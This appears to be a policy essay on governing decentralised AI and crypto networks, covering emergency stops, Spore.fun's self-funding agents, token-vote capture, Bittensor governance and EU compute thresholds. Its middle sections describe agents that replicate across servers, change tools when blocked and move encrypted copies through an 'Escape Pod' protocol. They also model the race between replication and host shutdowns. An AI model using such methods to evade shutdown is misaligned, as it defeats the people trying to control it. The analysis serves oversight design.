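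Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions gives $k$-oversight, then $k$ agents are enough to achieve it. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. Guarding against collusion by $k$ agents requires $(k+1)$-oversight, so that at least one agent outside the group could still have prevented the harm.

A payment that requires a planner, a checker and a payer to agree has three-oversight, because any of them can refuse it. But any of them can also block a legitimate payment. If each works correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 73 per cent of legitimate payments go through.

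The mathematical proof shows which agents could prevent harm, but not whether they would. It also requires a complete map of the possible decisions, with the harmful outcomes marked in advance. In an open network, designers may not know all the ways agents can act. Three agents that run the same model may also make the same mistake, which would make the safeguard much weaker than it appears.

### Emergency stops on blockchains

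The best-known early case is the attack on The DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on Ethereum. In 2016, after an attacker took money from the fund, most of Ethereum's participants adopted new software that changed the chain's records to recover the money. Others refused and continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic. The decision had broad support, but a few developers had to write the new software before anyone could adopt it.

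Smaller groups acted first in later cases. In May 2025, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two of the thieves' addresses. Holders of stake then voted on a software change to recover the frozen money. Elem and Talmon report that 90.9 per cent of the stake was in favour, with the Sui Foundation abstaining. The vote gave the recovery a clear mandate, but the thieves could have moved the money long before voting ended if the validators hadn't frozen it.

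In October 2022, validators of BNB Chain stopped the chain during a $570 million attack, which also suspended transactions by people who had nothing to do with the attack. After thefts from users' wallets, Bittensor went into a "safe mode" in 2024 that suspended ordinary transactions. If CVJ.ch is right that one foundation controls Bittensor, very few people had to agree to the suspension.

Quick containment in these cases relied on validators or key-holders who could coordinate without waiting for a general vote. Most of Elem and Talmon's 52 verified interventions also came without a general vote: 38 came from fixed key-holders, 9 from councils and 5 from votes or other community decisions. Community decisions had the highest average containment score, 87.8 per cent, but they include recoveries that followed an earlier freeze. Councils averaged 54.4 per cent and key-holders 38.0. The councils'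 higher score is encouraging, but nine cases are too few to show that councils work better than key-holders.

These are also the cases in which someone intervened. Elem and Talmon count 601 attacks that an emergency measure might have contained, but participants used such a measure in only 130 of them. Sometimes the power to act had expired. In November 2025, an attacker exploited two versions of the same kind of trading pool on Balancer, an exchange service. Its team could pause the newer version, but no one could still pause the older one because the period for doing so had ended. Expiry dates limit the abuse of emergency powers, but a network may want to renew those powers until it has good evidence that the code is safe.

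No group could stop Tornado Cash, whose code kept running despite sanctions and a co-founder's conviction. Its traffic fell sharply because of services around it, each of which could act alone. Hu and Rong cite two studies of this fall, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, also blocked Tornado Cash addresses holding about $75,000 in USDC.

These precedents are good evidence that a network can freeze payments and weaker evidence that it can stop a model. A frozen coin is useless everywhere because it exists only in the validators' shared record, but a model can still run on any machine that has the weights, even when the network that trained it has paused.

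### What could still stop Spore.fun's agents

Agents that fund themselves are harder to stop because nobody has to keep paying for them. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies the self-funding agents of Spore.fun, which run inside sealed hardware. An agent reproduces when its cryptocurrency token reaches a market value of $500,000, and destroys itself if the token doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations, but by 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

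Sources disagree about whether anyone can switch off Spore.fun's agents. Hu and Rong (2026) say that even the original deployers can't terminate them. But *Spore in the Wild*, an earlier study that draws on interviews with two of the core developers, says the developers can end any agent at will with their own "kill switch". The developers may have removed it since, but Hu and Rong cite only that study for their description of Spore.fun, so its account seems more reliable. Spore.fun is therefore a weaker example of an uncontrollable system than it first appears.

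The agents also depend on a host. The team behind Phala Network created Spore.fun, and Phala says its servers run the agents. Phala can't look inside the sealed machines, but it can disconnect them. An agent that hasn't already copied its keys and memory elsewhere may then lose its money along with its server.

Model suppliers have less power here, because Spore.fun's agents run their language model inside Phala's cluster. An agent that pays to use a commercial model is easier to cut off. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that some resellers, such as OpenRouter, accept cryptocurrency, so an agent can buy access without a bank account. A model's developer could ask a reseller to block a harmful customer, but an agent running published weights on its own rented server has no model supplier that could block it.

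Payments offer several places to intervene. Qu and colleagues note that under a blockchain's basic rules, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet. But the companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them, and a survey that Elem and Talmon cite found working functions for freezing funds on 16 of 166 blockchains. Spore.fun's agents also rely on outside services to launch and trade their tokens. Blocking those services would cut off an agent's income but not its savings. At a dollar an hour, the running cost Qu and colleagues mention for one inexpensive model, $114,072 would last 13 years. It would run out sooner if much of it were held in the agent's own token, whose price would probably collapse once trading stopped.

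Losing its audience could hurt an agent sooner. Spore.fun's agents attract buyers through posts on the social network X. X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, can suspend accounts it considers manipulative, and requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools. *Spore in the Wild* treats such services as a practical limit on the agents' independence.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence, which differ in what it takes to stop an agent:

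1. A person pays for the agent and supplies its accounts. Withdrawing its credentials or shutting down the program stops it.
2. The agent earns at least as much as it spends but still depends on one host or account. Closing that account stops it, however much money it has.
3. The agent rents new servers and copies itself onto them. The copies survive as a group if they multiply faster than hosts shut them down.
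4. The agent also changes its tools and methods when services block it.

At the third level, a shutdown succeeds only if hosts remove copies faster than the system makes new ones. Suppose there are 100 copies, and each starts another every 10 days on average. If hosts take an average of 8 days to shut down each copy, about 10 remain after 90 days, compared with about 450 if they take 12 days. Sharing alerts quickly could therefore determine whether hosts end an outbreak or lose control of it.

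Qu and colleagues argue that the parts needed for the fourth level already exist, but in April 2026 they saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. Only one of Spore.fun's 14 agents survived, which fits their assessment. That assessment may not hold for long, since agents are becoming more capable and cheaper to run.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes a live deployment of long-running agents that adapted when their income channels were blocked and their mass posting got little response. They moved to more suitable platforms, wrote more distinctive material and concentrated on building relationships. They also built an "Escape Pod" protocol, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere only after the group agrees that the agent's host has died. These are early signs from a handful of episodes, not a controlled test. But if harmful agents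 did the same, closing one server would only prompt them to move, so hosts would have to find and close all the copies at about the same time.

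## Who may set and change the rules

Hosts or guardians can stop a harmful system within an hour or two only if someone has already decided who they are, how many must agree and who hears complaints afterwards. Someone must also set stakes and audit rates, choose the witnesses for a log and write the software that participants download. Covenant AI's team made many of these decisions for Covenant-72B. Evidence on other arrangements comes mainly from blockchains and social networks. These have real users and often put real money at risk, but applying the evidence to AI requires some justification.

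### Six kinds of rule-maker

Suppose the participants in a training run disagree about a rollback that would cancel 500 rounds of work. A founding organisation could publish the older weights as the official version. A council or a vote of token holders could decide for the whole network. In a federation, each server would choose which version to run and which other servers to deal with. A standards body could publish a procedure for rollbacks, which participants might or might not adopt. A state could order the people it can identify to stop using the faulty version.

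| Rule-maker | Speed in an emergency | Easiest route to capture | Appeal | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token holders | Days to weeks | Buying or borrowing tokens | A new vote or a fork | Users of the network's software |
| Elected council | 60–90 minutes | Winning a few seats | The next election | Users of the network's software |
| Founding organisation | About 30 minutes | Controlling two or three keys | Often only leaving | Users of the network's software |
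| Federated servers | Minutes for each server | Running the largest servers | Moving to another server | One server and its links |
| Standards body | Months to years | Sending the most engineers | Objecting before adoption | Whoever adopts the standard |
| State | Days for a court order, years for a law | Lobbying | The courts | People, firms and equipment it can find |

The first three speeds come from Elem and Talmon's study of blockchain emergencies. The rest of the table is a judgement about how such bodies usually work.

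### Votes weighted by tokens

In September 2026, token holders of ZetaChain, a blockchain built to connect other blockchains, voted to close it and move their tokens to another chain, Solana. The Block's *ZetaChain votes to shut down Layer 1 network* (2026) reports that turnout was 58 per cent, against a required 40, and that 99.4 per cent of the votes were in favour. Hu and Rong list low participation as a well-documented weakness of token voting, along with power in proportion to wealth and the exclusion of people without tokens. The turnout was good by that standard, but it is measured in tokens rather than people, and on chains built with the same software a validator normally also votes for anyone who has staked tokens with it and doesn't vote.

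A quorum gives only weak protection against a small group. If 40 per cent of the tokens must be voted and a simple majority decides, holders of just over 20 per cent can pass a proposal. Opponents can also help a proposal pass by voting against it. With 25 per cent in favour and 16 per cent against, turnout is 41 per cent and the proposal passes. If the opponents had not voted, it would have missed the quorum and failed.

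After ZetaChain's vote to close, a later proposal must still set the final block, and the team won't put that to a vote until exchanges confirm how they will swap the tokens. The team argued for closing partly because it had to coordinate every security patch across dozens of independent validators. In August, the software's maintainers had disclosed attacks on six related chains, in which thieves took about $5.7 million. Months earlier, a researcher had warned about the flaw used in the attacks, but testers wrongly thought that nobody could exploit it on a live network.

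Large token holdings make it easier to capture a network's votes, even when the tokens belong to someone else. In 2020, after a businessman bought the company behind Steem, a social network on a blockchain, several exchanges used their customers' deposited tokens to vote out the network's elected operators. Many users responded by forking the chain and excluding the company's tokens. In 2022, an attacker used borrowed cryptocurrency to control a vote at Beanstalk, a digital-currency project, then approved a transfer of the project's funds and repaid the loan, all within a single transaction. Requiring people to hold tokens for some time before voting would stop an attack with briefly borrowed money, but not an outright purchase or an exchange that votes with its customers' deposits.

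Whoever decides which body votes on a proposal can also decide the result. On Cardano, a blockchain that divides powers among several bodies, a package that included a cut in the minimum fee for staking pools expired with the support of 34.5 per cent of pool stake. DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Review* reports that the cut soon came back as a separate proposal, on which pools have no vote. There is a reasonable case against letting pool operators veto a change to their own fees.

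Cardano also has a constitutional committee whose members serve fixed terms. According to DRepTalk's *Update Constitutional Committee 2026*, four seats expired this year, and the community held an election and then put the winners to an on-chain vote. Fixed terms let voters remove a member without proving wrongdoing.

Holders of Zcash, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, have less formal power over the protocol. Shielded Labs' *Governance Overview* explains that its polls are not binding and that a change takes effect when participants choose to install the new software. A corrected AI model would spread in much the same way. A poll before a rollback could at least show the maintainers whether a large group intends to keep the faulty version.

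### Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor

Covenant AI announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. In a post on X, its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie". Three people, known as the Triumvirate, hold the keys for network upgrades. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Dare's claim that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, effectively controls the Triumvirate and makes changes without consensus. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments of new coins to Covenant AI's subnets, removing the company's power to moderate its community channels, retiring its subnet infrastructure on his own authority, and timing large token sales to put pressure on it during disputes.

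Steeves replied to those four accusations the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports him saying that he can't suspend payments and has no privileges that other token holders lack. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's three subnets because they weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. On moderation, he said Dare had closed his own channels. Steeves admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, but said Dare was removing honest criticism and had kept his role as moderator. He said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He didn't address the claim that he controls the Triumvirate.

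Their accounts of the payments may describe the same event. Steeves acknowledged that his sales changed the payments, as any purchase or sale of a subnet's tokens does. A large holder can therefore reduce a team's income by selling tokens, without any special key. If that is what happened, taking the upgrade keys away from the Triumvirate wouldn't have protected Covenant AI.

Bittensor's documents support part of Dare's complaint. In the December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance*, foundation employees made proposals, which needed approval from a majority of a twelve-seat senate of large stakeholders. Each senator needed more than 2 per cent of the network's stake, including stake delegated by others, so seven members with little more than 14 per cent between them could approve a change. By mid-2026 this check was gone. The current version of *Governance* confirms that there is no on-chain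 voting and that the Triumvirate's keys all belong to the Opentensor Foundation. Any two of the three keys are enough to approve a change, and Bittensor's developer documentation calls this a "centralized model". These documents don't show that Steeves directs the key-holders, and BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation that he does.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, describes a replacement system that the network had not yet put into use. Up to 20 approved proposers would submit changes, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to agree. Up to 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners would then have one to two days to object. With all 32 seats filled, cancelling a proposal would take 17 votes, so it would go ahead even if 16 members voted against it and the rest did nothing. This schedule is fast enough for security patches, but it gives busy or sleeping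 reviewers little chance to stop a bad one.

The plan has some protection against a sudden takeover. Stakeholders would need a record of about 30 days to take a seat, and subnet owners would need a subnet at least 180 days old. But the limit is one seat per key, not per person, so someone with several keys and enough stake might hold several seats. The Triumvirate would also help control the only procedure for changing its own members.

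Bittensor's token fell 15 per cent within two hours of Dare's announcement. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports that other prominent subnet owners rejected his account. Cutler's *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility* (2026) reports that Astrid, a company active in Bittensor, pointed out that the network had kept running. Both the owners and Astrid have money at stake. The network's continued operation shows that Covenant AI couldn't bring it down by leaving, but doesn't show who can change the rules.

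Steeves proposed tying control of a subnet to tokens that its owner locks up for a long time, so that investors would have warning before an owner left. TAO Daily's *I’m Not Upset or Afraid* describes the proposal as part of an effort to prevent another such exit. The lock-up would protect investors but also make leaving more expensive for a team that objects to how the network is run.

### Servers that disconnect from one another

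Federated social networks such as Mastodon have no common rule-maker. Independent servers exchange posts, and each administrator sets local rules and can block any other server. When Gab, a site known for far-right content, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, many administrators blocked it. They couldn't close Gab or delete its posts, but they could stop those posts from reaching their own users. This is evidence that administrators acting separately can limit a server's reach without a vote. A block also cuts off everyone on the other server, including people who did nothing wrong. To restore contact, they have to persuade an administrator or move their account to another server.

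Companies that host AI agents could refuse requests from a badly run host in the same way. Disconnection works less well for a shared model whose participants average their weights with their neighbours'. Suppose machine A blocks machine C, but machine B still exchanges weights with both. C's weight is off by 3, and B takes a third of its new weight from each of the three machines, so B ends up off by 1. If A then takes half its weight from B, A is off by 0.5 despite the block. To avoid this error, A's operator would have to disconnect from every machine that accepts C's weights, or persuade the operators of those machines to block C too.

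### Whether anyone can govern these systems

Hu and Rong believe that rules for decentralised AI should be part of the protocols it runs on, because a protocol can make a forbidden action fail, whereas an ordinary law punishes it afterwards. They discuss two draft standards for agents on Ethereum. ERC-8004 sets up registries of identities, reputations and checks, so that an unregistered agent can't build a reputation or be found by customers. ERC-8183 holds back payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. Neither is mature or in wide use, and both apply only to agents that choose to use them, so an agent could avoid them by moving to a more permissive chain.

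Building rules into code gives power to whoever writes the code, so Hu and Rong set four conditions:

- **Legitimacy.** The people making the rules need some accepted authority to do so, which democratic institutions usually supply.
- **Contestability.** People must be able to challenge and change the rules, for example through upgrades, forks or expiry dates.
- **Transparency.** Published code isn't enough. People also need a readable account of the values and trade-offs behind it.
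- **Non-domination.** No designer, rich token holder or machine operator should be able to impose arbitrary decisions on everyone else.

Bittensor does fairly well on transparency, since it openly describes who holds its keys, but badly on legitimacy and non-domination, because one foundation appointed all three key-holders. By contrast, nobody can change Tornado Cash's running code, which prevents arbitrary changes but also corrections. Some tension between the conditions is probably unavoidable, because any power to correct a protocol can also be abused. Expiry dates and divided keys reduce the danger, but the four conditions don't determine how much delay is worth accepting in return.

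Long is more optimistic and expects open, shared training to lower the overall risk from advanced AI, despite the No-Off Problem. Small countries and firms could own part of a leading model by contributing computing power. Companies would have less reason to race one another if pooling their computers gave better results. Users could see what went into the model because the data and training recipe would be public.

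The argument about racing depends on pooled computing overtaking the largest companies. Long points out that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times the draw of the 350,000 AI chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. That shows how much computing power payments can mobilise, but mining machines can't train language models, and training runs over the internet are still too small to put much pressure on the leading companies. Long also concedes that participants with more computing power would have more influence, which would leave a small country with little.

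Public records help investigators after a model has been poisoned, a real advantage over a secret commercial run, but they wouldn't reveal a backdoor that a participant had hidden in an update. The claim that public data and methods remove the risk of poisoned models altogether is therefore too strong.

The main argument against calling these systems ungovernable is that the law can still be enforced against the people around them, such as developers, hosts, chip sellers and exchanges. Hu and Rong partly agree. They expect sealed-hardware makers, blockchain maintainers and certification bodies to remain identifiable, and think regulating this smaller group would be easier than finding anonymous owners. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when these people should act. Hu and Rong want them to build in limits before an agent starts, while the main argument relies on ordering them to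 intervene once something goes wrong.

The cases support the legal approach more than Hu and Rong's argument suggests. During Covenant-72B's training, a court could have ordered its team to stop or asked Cloudflare to close the storage accounts. Spore.fun's agents still depend on Phala and X, and sanctions reduced Tornado Cash's traffic even though its code kept running. A limit in that code might have worked better, but the developers would have had to be willing to add it.

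Neither laws nor protocols do much about a model downloaded to a private laptop. The owner may be impossible to find, and a program that needs no registry, payment or outside service never has to follow a protocol's rules. Laws and protocols could still restrict what the model does once its owner connects it to a bank, an airline or another agent.

### Legal duties and missing providers

The EU AI Act places its main duties on providers, the people or organisations that develop an AI system or model and release it under their own name. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a language model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations. Training Covenant-72B took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$, so Covenant AI would probably be a provider if it offers the model in the EU. The Act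 exempts providers of many openly licensed models from some documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which for Covenant-72B would be about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The team's final fine-tuning used about $6.4 \times 10^{21}$, or 1.3 per cent of the original training. An outsider who removed the model's safeguards with a similar amount of computation would fall far below the threshold.

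The Act sets separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Anyone who substantially modifies one can take over the provider's duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, these systems will have to record events automatically, and providers and the organisations using the systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Such records would help someone contest a rejected job application. An ordinary travel agent like the one that cancelled Ben's seat would probably not count as high-risk, so Ben couldn't rely on these logging requirements.

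Hu and Rong object that even the open-source exemptions assume an identifiable provider. The Act has no provision for a pseudonymous developer or an agent that pays for itself. Courts have tried delivering legal papers to anonymous people as blockchain tokens, which may give them notice but doesn't reveal who they are. Another proposal would create "Algorithmic Corporations", legal entities that humans own and AI systems operate, so that a victim would have someone to sue. But Hu and Rong warn that the owners might take the blame for a system they can't change or stop.

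### Rules based on computing power

Many rules for powerful models depend on how much computation went into training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used about a twentieth of the computation in the EU threshold. If the computation used for internet training kept growing 20-fold a year, a run could pass the EU threshold around March 2027.

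Passing the threshold would matter only if someone reported it. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A new executive order revoked the American reporting requirement in January 2025. Export controls on advanced chips have a similar weakness, since they don't by themselves show who is using a chip after its sale or for what. Meters built into chips could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use.

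Rahman concludes that spreading training across many sites weakens threshold rules, but that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections together could restore oversight. This conclusion comes from modelling, not from a working inspection system. If no company organises a training run, regulators would also have to decide who must add up and report the total.

### An internet-style network of institutions

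In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for compulsory testing of advanced AI before release, common standards and incident reporting. They also suggested exploring a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing and reporting but doubts that one central institution should organise them.

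Komaitis takes the internet as his model. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries allocate network addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names and other identifiers. None of them runs the whole internet. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, response teams appeared in different countries and industries, and in 1990 they set up the forum FIRST to share information. He wants AI safety institutes to work similarly, each with its own expertise but using common methods, so that a test in Nairobi would be comparable with one in London. Institutes would need accreditation and controlled access to models.

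The response teams are the most useful precedent for distributed AI because victims and hosts often hold different pieces of the evidence. For example, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed each other's records to trace the July attack. A standing forum might have brought those records together sooner, and could warn small hosts about an agent that keeps moving between servers.

Standards bodies have less power over someone who refuses to cooperate. A network has a strong reason to follow internet standards, because otherwise it can't communicate with other networks, but a person running a harmful model on their own computer has no similar reason to comply. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is also much more concentrated than the internet was, so the institutes he proposes would depend on governments to make companies give them access. His proposal could spread expertise among many countries, but states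 would still hold the power to compel anyone.
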